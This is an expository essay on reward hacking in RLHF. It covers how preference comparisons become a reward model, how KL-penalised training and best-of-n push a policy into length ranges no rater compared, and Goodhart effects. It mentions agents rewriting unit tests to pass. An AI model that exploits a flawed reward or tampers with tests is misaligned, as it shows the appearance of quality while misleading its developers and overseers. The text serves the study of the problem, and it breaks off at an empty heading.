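# Reward hacking from a narrow range of feedback

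## How comparisons become a reward, and how the reward is optimised

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models on people's judgements of which answers are better. Developers first fit a model that predicts those judgements, then adjust the language model until its answers get high scores from the first model. The predictions may be accurate for the kinds of answer that people judged but badly wrong for other kinds, and training can lead the language model to produce answers for which they are wrong.

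Suppose a developer wants a system that answers questions from the public. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The answers run from 50 to 300 words, and the longer one usually wins, because at these lengths a longer answer tends to leave less out. The developer fits a model to the raters' choices, then trains the system to get high scores from that model. The trained system answers every question with 2,000 words. Its scores are higher than before, but the same raters would reject most of what it writes.

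A *feature* is a measurable property of a response, such as its length, the confidence of its tone, or how much it praises the user. A *comparison* is a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The *comparison range* is the interval of a feature's values that occur among the compared responses, which for length is 50 to 300 words in this case. Longer responses lie in the *untested region*. *True utility* is how good a response is by the standard the developer intends the training to serve. Nobody observes it directly, so the developer fits a *reward model* to the comparisons and uses it to score each response. This score is the *proxy reward*, which training maximises in place of true utility. The *policy* is the system that writes the responses. Mathematically, it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

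The numbers in this case are invented, but the pattern is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give nearly the same example and report that in other experiments they have had models write very long answers where a short one would be better. Published averages show a milder effect. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a model on WebGPT, a set of human judgements of answers to open-ended questions. The model's answers averaged 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) before reinforcement learning and 230 afterwards, while the answers in the comparison data averaged 169. These averages don't show whether the policy went beyond the range of lengths in the comparison data, since some of the compared answers may well have been longer than 230 tokens.

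The opening case also assumes that the raters are right. In human preference data, the chosen responses are generally longer than the rejected ones, according to *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024). *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove this bias but acknowledges that part of the preference is reasonable, because people often want detail and detail takes space. Part of it may be a mistake. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that raters struggle to evaluate complex answers and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. In the opening case, the reward model is right at 200 words and wrong at 2,000, but if length misleads the raters, it is already wrong at 200.

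In the standard procedure, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, both answers in a comparison come from the model before reinforcement learning, when it has only learned to imitate demonstrations. The comparisons therefore cover only the narrow range of answers the model writes at that stage.

### From comparisons to a reward model

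A comparison carries no score. A rater who picks answer A over answer B leaves open whether A is excellent or merely less bad, so the developer needs a rule that connects choices to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent, and a three-point lead gives about 95 per cent.

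A reward model might have a single term that gives half a point for every 100 words. A 300-word answer then scores 1.5 and a 100-word answer 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that raters will choose the longer answer in about 73% of such pairs. If they choose it in 88%, the gap should be 2, and the term should give a full point per 100 words. Fitting makes this adjustment for all the comparisons at once. The developer maximises the average of ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) to find the reward function that makes the raters' actual choices most probable.

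*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) justifies the formula using the theory of choice. In this account, a rater perceives the reward of each response plus a random error, and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model. The simple version also assumes that all raters share one underlying reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) stresses that this is doubtful, because raters differ in expertise, attention and values.

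As Liu and colleagues describe, developers usually build a reward model by replacing a pretrained language model's output layer with a component that returns one number. That number depends on the model's internal representation of the prompt and response, which in LLaMA 7B is a list of 4,096 values. If the representation is held fixed and the new component is linear, fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' representations. Real reward models have no explicit term for length, but length can affect the score through any combination of values that varies with it.

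The predicted preference depends only on the difference in reward between the two answers. Adding 100 points to both answers in the example leaves the gap at 1 and the prediction at 73 per cent. Since both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, the developer could add a different amount for each prompt without changing the fit. Zeng and colleagues note that no unique reward function maximises the likelihood, though fixing the reward of one reference response can restore uniqueness. Gao and colleagues deal with this by shifting each reward model so that the initial policy scores zero on average.

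This freedom does no harm in training, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt raises every policy's expected reward equally and doesn't change how the policies rank. The problem in the opening case arises instead because the reward model was fitted only to differences between responses that somebody compared, and none of those had 2,000 words. The one-term reward model still gives a 2,000-word answer 10 points, because it extrapolates at half a point per 100 words.

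### The training objective

With the reward model in hand, the developer looks for a policy whose responses score well. Maximising the score alone is risky because the reward model is imperfect, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected proxy reward when prompts x come from the training set and the policy π writes the responses y. The second is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. For a single prompt it is the sum, over all responses, of π(y) · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)), measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely write. The coefficient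 β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat. In practice, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) optimises this objective in small steps. In each step it samples responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones somewhat more likely.

The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference policy towards the responses with the highest proxy reward. In the opening case, suppose the reference policy writes 200-word answers, except that one in 1,000 runs to 2,000 words. At half a point per 100 words, the ordinary answers score 1 and the rare ones 10. A policy that always writes the long answer gains about 9 points over the reference policy, and its KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. With β at 0.1, the penalty is only 0.7 points, so always writing the long answer is much better than keeping the reference policy. With β at 2, the penalty is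 nearly 14 points, so keeping the reference policy is better. The best policy under the objective generally lies between these two, because the exact solution multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with r/β.

Singhal and colleagues tried two penalty coefficients on WebGPT. With a coefficient of 0.04, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens and the proxy reward rose from −0.45 to 0.25. With 0.12, the average answer grew to only 120 tokens, but the reward reached only −0.06. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the answers from the 0.12 policy in 45 per cent of pairs. The stronger penalty therefore restrained length but appeared to reduce quality somewhat, although the researchers warn that these simulated judges may themselves favour long answers. They could not raise the coefficient much further because larger values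 interfered with training.

The penalty depends only on probabilities. If the reference policy is equally unlikely to write a carefully sourced answer and a padded one, the penalty for moving to either is the same. In discussing KL divergence as a measure of optimisation, Gao and colleagues make the related point that a policy can move a long way without gaining any reward, and that a very small, well-aimed change could alter its behaviour substantially.

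### Best-of-n

A developer can also use the reward model without retraining any model. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest proxy reward. Liu and colleagues describe this as reranking responses with the reward model.

Raising n strengthens the optimisation, much as lowering β does, but it leaves the policy unchanged. A larger batch is more likely to include the policy's rare responses. If one answer in 1,000 runs to 2,000 words, a batch of 16 contains such an answer only 1.6 per cent of the time, while a batch of 1,000 contains one 63 per cent of the time. Whenever a batch contains one, the one-term reward model picks it.

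A simple formula limits how far best-of-n can depart from the policy it samples, which makes the method convenient for experiments. The KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) takes this bound from earlier theoretical work, and Gao and colleagues use it as the divergence itself. The formula gives 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000, and only about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tried. Best-of-n stays near its starting point because every candidate comes from the original policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the last step produced.

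The proxy can be a simple measure, such as length, instead of a learned model. Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from their starting model and kept the longest, which is best-of-8 with length as the reward. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, the simulated judges preferred the longest answer to an ordinary one in 57 per cent of pairs. On WebGPT they preferred it in 48 per cent, so selecting for length alone gave no improvement there.

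### What counts as reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is a rise in proxy reward accompanied by a fall in true utility. Liu and colleagues use a looser definition, counting a policy as hacking when its responses earn high predicted reward without correspondingly high true utility. That would include a policy whose answers merely stop improving. Wang and colleagues require true quality to get worse, as the definition here does. Anyone who selects on a noisy score should expect some shortfall between predicted and actual quality, and the stricter definition has the practical advantage of not counting that shortfall alone as hacking. It also makes hacking harder to demonstrate, because one has to measure true utility or use a substitute, such as a designed utility that an experimenter writes down in advance.

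*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from some policy to another raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. In its example, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 against 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 against 2).

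Almost every proxy fails this test. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all policies are allowed, including those that choose at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one of them is constant. The result is so broad because a pair counts as hackable if any possible change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, and they call their definitions conservative. For a particular reward model, it matters whether optimisation actually makes such a change. They depict true reward as typically rising with the proxy for a while, then falling as the proxy keeps rising. In the opening example, true reward would start to fall somewhere beyond 300 words.

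This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that optimising a proxy improves performance on the true objective at first, but worsens it once the two are no longer correlated.

That correlation can fail for reasons unrelated to the comparison range. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers are better and also happen to be longer. The reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy then adds words without adding information. A developer could catch this fault within the comparison range by padding a 150-word answer to 200 words and finding that raters don't like it any better. The same check would not reveal a problem in the opening case, where answers do improve as they grow from 150 words to 200.

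Agents can also reach the same result by tampering with tests or graders, for instance by rewriting the unit tests their code has to pass. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) classes this separately from exploiting a learned reward.

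## What comparisons within a range leave undetermined

The reward model in the opening case gives a 2,000-word answer 10 points, although the raters would reject it. More comparisons of the same kind would not correct the score, as two possible true utilities show. *Rising* utility gains half a point for every extra 100 words, at any length. *Peaked* utility does the same up to 300 words, then loses half a point for every extra 100. The two agree about every answer between 50 and 300 words, so comparisons in that range cannot distinguish them. At 2,000 words, however, rising utility is 8.5 points above its value at 300 words, and peaked utility is 8.5 points below.

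Raters who compare only answers of 50 to 300 words would choose each answer with the same probability under either utility. Any set of labels, however large, is therefore as probable under rising utility as under peaked utility. Given the same labels, a learning algorithm returns the same reward model, or the same distribution over reward models if it uses random numbers. Between 300 and 2,000 words, rising utility gains 8.5 points and peaked utility loses 8.5, so whatever change the model predicts will be wrong by at least 8.5 points for one of them. This result does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula, because even raters who could report the exact utility of every answer they read would report the same numbers in both cases.

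Statisticians call a quantity *partially identifiable* when unlimited data narrow it down without determining it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out how much ambiguity about a reward remains for several kinds of data, including comparisons. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) models a data source as a function that turns the true reward into data, and groups rewards that produce the same data. A learner that relies on the source could converge to any reward in the group, and rising and peaked utility belong to the same group.

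This ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the group leads to the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* points out that a developer who wants an optimal policy needs only a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Rising and peaked utility meet that standard while the policy writes between 50 and 300 words, because both are highest at 300. If the policy can write 2,000 words, the two have different optimal lengths.

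A reward model could still be right beyond 300 words. If true utility keeps rising, the straight line is correct. But a correct prediction there must depend partly on something other than the comparisons, such as the form of the model or its pretraining.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) classes misgeneralisation from correctly labelled data as a fundamental problem, one that developers could fully overcome only by using a different method. That seems too strong for a single known feature such as length, because a developer who suspects a problem with it can ask raters to compare 2,000-word answers. The claim is more plausible for all features and their combinations, because no set of comparisons could cover them all.

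### Features that never differ within a pair

In the opening case, length varied, but other features may be the same in both answers of every pair. Suppose the original policy always praises users who submit an essay and never praises anyone else. Praise then appears in the data, but raters never choose between an answer with praise and one without.

In a linear reward model, r = w · φ, where φ lists the features of a response and w gives each feature a weight. The predicted preference between answers A and B depends on

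r(A) − r(B) = Σₖ wₖ (φₖ(A) − φₖ(B)).

If A and B contain equal praise, the praise term in their reward difference is zero whatever its weight. Changing the weight from −5 to +5 therefore changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the likelihood of the data. Liu and colleagues state the general rule that comparisons can identify only the directions in weight space that affect differences in reward.

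The fitting procedure still returns a value for the weight. *ENCORE* (2025), which concerns reward models that combine scores for several safety rules, derives the gradient for a single weight. The gradient is a sum over pairs, and each term is the difference in the corresponding feature multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the model already predicts the pair. If the feature never differs within a pair, the gradient is zero and the weight stays at its initial value. If the developer adds a ridge penalty, which penalises the square of each weight, the praise weight shrinks to zero because no data counteract the penalty. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) describes regularisation as carefully controlled additional information. In the praise example, regularisation is the only information about the weight, and it comes from the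 developer.

With a weight of zero on praise, the reward model neither rewards nor penalises flattery, even if people dislike it. Features that vary together are a bigger problem, because the model can reward the wrong one. Suppose that in every pair each extra 100 words comes with exactly one extra source, and that raters value each source at half a point and the words themselves at nothing. The comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights, 0.5. If both start at zero, gradient descent moves them equally and gives 0.25 to each. If the length weight starts at 0.3 and the source weight at zero, they end at 0.4 and 0.1. A policy then gets 0.25 or 0.4 points for every 100 words it adds without a source, although raters give those words no value. Length and number of sources can each stay within the tested range, because only their combination is new.

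Coverage can also be present but too thin. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example in which raters compare two actions many times but compare one of them with a third action only once. The single comparison has about a 27 per cent chance of going against the true preference. When it does, the maximum-likelihood estimate can give a weight the wrong sign and lead the policy to choose an inferior action. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however many times raters repeat the first comparison.

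A reward model built from a language model has no separate weight for praise or length. Developers usually train all the parameters together, so fitting the model to differences in accuracy or length can also change how praise affects the score. Praise may come to raise or lower the score even if no comparison bears on it directly.

### What the model does beyond the range

When a feature did vary in the comparisons, as length did, the form of the reward model determines how it extrapolates. A model with a separate score for each length has no prediction for 2,000 words. A model that averages over the most similar compared answers gives a 2,000-word answer roughly the same score as a 300-word one. A linear model keeps changing the score at the same rate as length increases. All three may fit the comparisons about equally well.

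Comparisons between short answers sometimes contain a faint sign that utility declines at greater lengths. Suppose true utility is 0.6L − 0.035L², where L is the length in hundreds of words. This curve peaks at about 860 words and is below zero at 2,000. Raters would prefer a 175-word answer to a 50-word one in 65.7 per cent of pairs, and a 300-word answer to a 175-word one in 63.2 per cent. A straight line that matches the curve at 50 and 300 words predicts 64.5 per cent for both. A developer would need several thousand comparisons to detect this discrepancy reliably, and would then need a model with a curved term to use it. Peaked utility produces no such discrepancy, because it is exactly straight up to 300 words.

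Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied feedforward networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. They trained the networks on nonlinear functions over a limited region and examined the predictions outside it. Almost immediately beyond the region, the predictions became straight lines in every direction away from the origin, with a linear fit explaining more than 99 per cent of their variation. This held for networks of different depths and widths. Such networks learn many nonlinear functions easily inside the region, but they failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions outside it. The slope outside depends on the training data and the direction, so it need not equal the slope inside.

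Linear targets were easier, but only when the training inputs covered all directions. Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when one input had the same value in every training example, much as praise does within every pair above. They connect this to misleading correlations, such as when a collection of images shows camels only in deserts. Some combinations of features are then missing, and the network may extrapolate wrongly.

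Their proof that predictions become linear covers two-layer networks of infinite width, trained to minimise squared error with infinitely small steps. Reward models, by contrast, take sequences of tokens, learn from comparisons and start from a pretrained network. Their last layer is linear in the internal representation, but the representation need not be linear in the answer's length. If the representation has a maximum size, the reward has a maximum too, so it cannot keep changing linearly with length. It might level off after 300 words or even fall. The theorem therefore cannot be used to predict how a particular reward model will score a 2,000-word answer. It does show that a network flexible enough to represent a peak may still not learn one, because gradient descent favours some extrapolations over others even when they fit the data equally well.

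Xu and colleagues also report that networks extrapolate well when their architecture or input features already contain the right nonlinearities. For example, networks designed to operate on graphs could find shortest paths in graphs of sizes not seen in training. If pretraining gives a language model a feature that tracks padding, a reward linear in that feature could fall as answers grow longer.

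Theories that guarantee good results from human feedback have to assume that these gaps don't exist. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which the true reward is linear in known features and the learner has access to true rewards instead of comparisons. If the features vary in every direction, the learner can identify the true weights with high probability given enough prompts, but if the features do not span the space, it cannot identify the weights exactly.

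They then show that a policy can do well without it. The policy's shortfall from the optimum shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, provided that the part of every response's features outside the directions covered in training is small and shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. In the praise example, that part would not shrink, because more pairs with equal praise add no variation in praise. For length, the guarantee depends instead on the reward being linear. Any variation in length covers the whole length direction, so if the true reward were linear, answers of up to 300 words would be enough to determine the reward at 2,000 words. A utility that peaks at some length is not linear, and Li and colleagues warn that their bounds may not capture the risks when human preferences are nonlinear.

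### Why held-out accuracy misses the error

Developers commonly set aside some comparisons and count how often the reward model scores the answer that raters chose higher than the other one. If these comparisons come from the same range as the rest, the count cannot distinguish a utility that keeps rising from one that peaks, because both predict the same choice in every pair.

Accuracy is even less informative than the raters' choices themselves. In the curved example, true utility rises up to 860 words, so the curve and the straight line both score the longer answer higher in every pair between 50 and 300 words. Their accuracy is therefore identical, but the changes they give from 300 to 2,000 words differ by more than 11 points.

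*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines a *reward-model generalisation gap* as the mismatch between how well a reward model predicts preferences among the responses that supplied the comparisons and how well it predicts them among the optimised policy's responses. A held-out test from the original range measures only the first. Measuring the second requires labelled responses from the optimised policy. Casper and colleagues likewise argue that over-optimisation is hard to detect during training without labelled examples from the regions the policy is exploring.

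*reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models on transformed inputs, such as paraphrases, because small changes to an input can greatly worsen the performance of a model that does well on standard benchmarks. These tests can expose errors that a random held-out sample misses. But a 200-word paraphrase of a 200-word answer cannot test how the reward model scores 2,000-word answers.

### Other causes of the same behaviour

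A policy may also write long, poor answers because its raters mistakenly favour length. In that case, asking the same raters about 2,000-word answers may only produce more wrong labels. Careful raters can err too. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

The reward model may also give length credit for the information that comes with it, even when the labels are right. If some of the compared answers were long but uninformative, the data can separate length from information, and more comparisons of that kind would help. If none were, the data don't determine how much weight each should get, as with words and sources above, and the misleading correlation becomes a coverage problem.

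Some reward models cannot represent the true utility. A reward that is linear in length has no peak, even if raters compare thousands of 2,000-word answers. Fitting it to the wider range produces a compromise slope that is wrong at some lengths. Casper and colleagues describe broader limits of this sort. People's preferences depend on circumstances that the text of a response does not record, and a single score cannot represent raters who disagree. In the studies they cite, agreement among annotators, or between annotators and researchers, ranges from 63 to 77 per cent.

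In a pure range failure, the labels are correct, the model predicts accurately inside the range, and its form can represent the truth. A developer can test for this by having reliable judges compare answers from the untested region, then refitting the same model with those comparisons added. If the error disappears and accuracy inside the range stays high, missing coverage was the likely cause. If the model still can't fit both short and long answers, its form is probably the cause.

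### The closest type of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for high proxy values also selects for favourable noise. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the path connecting the proxy to the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades without teaching them anything. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves other agents pursuing their own goals.

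Range failure is closest to extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between extremal and regressional Goodhart to the difference between extrapolation and interpolation, and describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate because they involve a sharp change in behaviour. Gao and colleagues also classify a reward model's failure outside its training distribution as extremal, but they use their example of adding words without information to illustrate causal Goodhart.

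Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal effects into two types. *Model insufficiency* occurs when a simplified relationship is accurate enough in the observed region but breaks down elsewhere. They give the example of a low-degree polynomial fitted where the higher-order terms are small. Approximating the curved utility above with a straight line has the same problem. In a *change in regime*, the relationship itself is different in the new region. For example, above a certain layer of the atmosphere, wind speed no longer follows its usual relation to height. Peaked utility changes regime at 300 words. More comparisons inside the range can in principle reveal the curve, but not the change at 300 words.

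This case does not exactly match extremal Goodhart, which is defined by extreme values of the proxy. A 200-word answer with no sources may be ordinary in both length and number of sources, and untested only because that length and that number of sources never occurred together.

### Whether pretraining supplies the missing penalty

The contrast between rising and peaked utility leaves out what a language model learns before it is trained on any comparisons. Its training text includes many complaints about long-winded writing, and its internal representation may well separate thorough answers from padded ones. A reward model built on that representation might penalise a 2,000-word answer even though no comparison included an answer that long.

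This is a good objection to any claim that the reward model must get long answers wrong, but a representation of padding does not determine how padding affects the reward. The reward model's new output layer still has to learn from the comparisons which features are good. If some 250-word answers rambled and lost to tighter ones, the reward model can learn a penalty for rambling, and at 2,000 words that penalty might outweigh the reward for length. If none of the compared answers rambled, the comparisons don't determine the effect of rambling, just as they don't determine the effect of praise.

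Pretraining can also bias the reward in the wrong direction. Casper and colleagues give the example of a base model in which a confident tone correlates with correct answers. The reward model learns to score a confident tone highly, and training then reinforces confidence in the policy.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) tries to make better use of the pretrained representation by keeping the language model's original output layer and training the representation to continue generating text while it also learns to predict preferences. The paper describes reliable generalisation to unseen responses as an open problem, which suggests that pretraining does not reliably close the gap on its own. Pretraining probably helps more with features such as verbosity, which people have written about for centuries, than with faults that a policy may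 develop but that hardly occur in human writing.

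## How optimisation reaches the untested region

The reward model's error about 2,000-word answers matters only if optimisation moves the policy towards such answers. The training objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate when that happens, at least for an ideal optimiser.

### The optimal policy

For a single prompt and a fixed proxy reward r, the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

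where the sums run over all responses y and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves it with a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β (ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Since β and λ are the same for every response, ln π(y) equals ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. The optimal policy is therefore

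π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the reference policy with an exponential *tilt* towards high proxy reward.

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) rewrites the objective, for any policy q, as β ln Z − β · KL(q ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every q, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals π*, so no other policy does as well. Multiplying the rewards and β by the same number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the reward model is also known.

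Z cancels when one compares two responses. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns reward hacking in image generators, gives the resulting odds:

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

In the earlier example, one in 1,000 of the reference policy's answers runs to 2,000 words and scores 9 points more than the ordinary 200-word ones. With β at 2, the tilt multiplies the odds of a long answer by e^4.5, or about 90, which raises the share of long answers from 0.1 to 8 per cent. With β at 1, it multiplies the odds by about 8,100, and the share rises to 89 per cent.

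When lengths vary continuously, the result depends on how quickly long answers become rare. Suppose each extra 100 words makes an answer ten times rarer under the reference policy. Those 100 words also add half a point of reward, so the tilt multiplies the answer's relative probability by exp(0.5/β). With β at 0.25, this factor is 7.4, and long answers remain rarer than short ones. With β at 0.2, it is 12.2, so each extra 100 words makes an answer 1.2 times as common, and the most probable answers are the longest ones the system can write.

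The change is more gradual if the reference lengths follow a bell curve, because long answers then become rare at an increasing rate. If the average is 200 words and the standard deviation is 50, the optimal policy has the same spread and an average of 200 + 12.5/β words. With β at 0.2, the average is about 262 words, which is inside the comparison range. With β at 0.1, it is 325 words, and 69 per cent of answers exceed 300 words, compared with 2 per cent before optimisation. The formula for the optimal policy contains the proxy reward and the reference policy but not the range of the comparisons, so nothing in the solution changes at 300 words.

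### Whether the KL penalty keeps the policy near the data

One objection is that the optimised policy should write the kinds of answer that raters have compared, because the comparisons usually come from the reference policy and the penalty keeps the optimised policy close to it.

The penalty for leaving is smaller than this suggests. Suppose the reference policy gives an untested region a probability of 0.001, and the optimised policy gives it 0.5. If the relative probabilities within the region and outside it stay the same, the KL divergence is

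0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.001) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.999) = 3.107 − 0.346 ≈ 2.76 nats.

The move incurs a penalty of 2.76β and adds half the difference in average proxy reward between the region and everything else. It therefore increases the objective when that difference exceeds about 5.5β. With β at 0.1, the threshold is 0.55 points, which the one-term reward model gives for 110 extra words. For a region with a reference probability of one in a million, the penalty is 6.2β, and the threshold at the same β is only about 1.2 points.

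It is also hard to tell from a KL figure which responses the policy now favours. Best-of-42 has a divergence of 2.76 nats by the usual formula, but only about 4 per cent of its answers come from the highest-scoring thousandth of the reference policy's responses. For half its answers to come from there, n must be 693, which gives a divergence of 5.5 nats.

Another weakness, described in *ARMOR* (2026), is that the penalty discourages responses that the reference policy rarely writes but does little to prevent the policy from no longer producing good responses. The policy can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference policy already uses them. A very large coefficient does not solve this, because it also discourages useful changes.

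Developers may also weaken the penalty by periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the optimal policy after k such rounds is the same as after one round with β/k. In the two-length example with β at 2, the share of long answers is 8 per cent after one round and 89 per cent after two. In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower β gave matching proxy rewards, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward. The true reward can therefore depend on the path that training takes, which the formula for the optimum does not include.

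Some developers drop the KL penalty altogether. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large-scale training on reasoning tasks that succeeded without one. It describes KL control as a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage from a faulty proxy but does not fix the proxy.

#### Regions with zero probability

The penalty does give complete protection against any response that the reference policy has zero probability of writing, because the tilt multiplies that probability and the result is still zero. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this to tasks that a response either passes or fails. If the reference policy has no chance of passing, neither does any policy at a finite KL divergence from it.

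Language models generally give every next token a nonzero probability, so exact zeros come mainly from restrictions on sampling, such as a maximum length. A small positive probability gives much weaker protection than an exact zero. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that if all proxy rewards lie between −B and B, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of e^(2B/β). With B = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is about 485 million.

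In practice, an optimiser cannot exploit a response it never samples, but reinforcement learning can reach rare responses in stages. In the bell-curve example, a 325-word answer is 2.5 standard deviations above the original average. Once training has raised the average to 325 words, a 450-word answer is no more unusual than a 325-word answer was at the start.

#### Comparisons that cover everything the policy can write

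Kang's results also support a stronger version of the objection. Under some technical conditions, unlimited comparisons determine the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, on every response the reference policy can produce. This holds if the compared responses are drawn at random from the reference policy and the true reward belongs to the class of rewards the developer fits. Optimisation cannot reach responses outside that policy's range, so no reachable region stays untested. Kang also proves that the expected loss from picking the response with the highest fitted reward falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, if the best response beats all others by a fixed margin under every reward in the class.

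The opening case violates the first assumption because its comparisons contain no answer longer than 300 words. Even random sampling can leave large gaps in a finite dataset. Ten thousand comparisons contain 20,000 responses, so a kind of response with probability 0.001 appears about 20 times, probably for 20 different prompts. One with probability one in a million has a 98 per cent chance of not appearing at all. The number of comparisons needed to include a region grows in proportion to its rarity, but the KL divergence needed to move the policy there grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. The policy can therefore reach regions that the data are very unlikely to cover with a relatively small KL divergence.

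### An example where selection first helps and then harms

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) gives an example in which the effect of best-of-n can be calculated exactly. The proxy reward x of a random response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so x is also the response's percentile. True reward is proportional to x^12 (1 − x), which rises until x = 12/13, or about 0.92, and then falls to zero at x = 1. The proxy therefore ranks responses correctly up to about the 92nd percentile and in reverse order above it.

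The highest of n random scores has probability density n x^(n−1). The expected true reward under best-of-n is therefore proportional to

n ∫₀¹ x^(n+11) (1 − x) dx = n (1/(n+12) − 1/(n+13)) = n / ((n+12)(n+13)).

This expression is largest at n = 12 and n = 13, where it equals 0.02 in both cases, and it falls for every larger n. Khalaf and colleagues scale the true reward so that the best possible response scores 1, which gives these values:

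| n | KL divergence (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 2.93 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| 156 | 4.06 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

At n = 156, selection is no better than taking a single random response, and with larger batches it is worse. True reward falls from 0.68 to 0.19 while the proxy rises only from 0.92 to 0.99, so the decline is hard to detect from the proxy.

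About 8 per cent of the reference policy's responses lie beyond the peak in this example. Untested regions may be much rarer, and replacing the 12 with a larger number p represents such cases. The peak then lies at x = p/(p+1), the best batch size is p or p + 1, and the benefit disappears at n = p(p+1). If only one response in 1,000 lies beyond the peak, p is 999 and true reward still declines, but only after n reaches about 1,000.

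The example has no raters or fitted reward model. It shows what happens when a proxy misranks the highest-scoring responses, whatever the cause.

#### The hacking threshold

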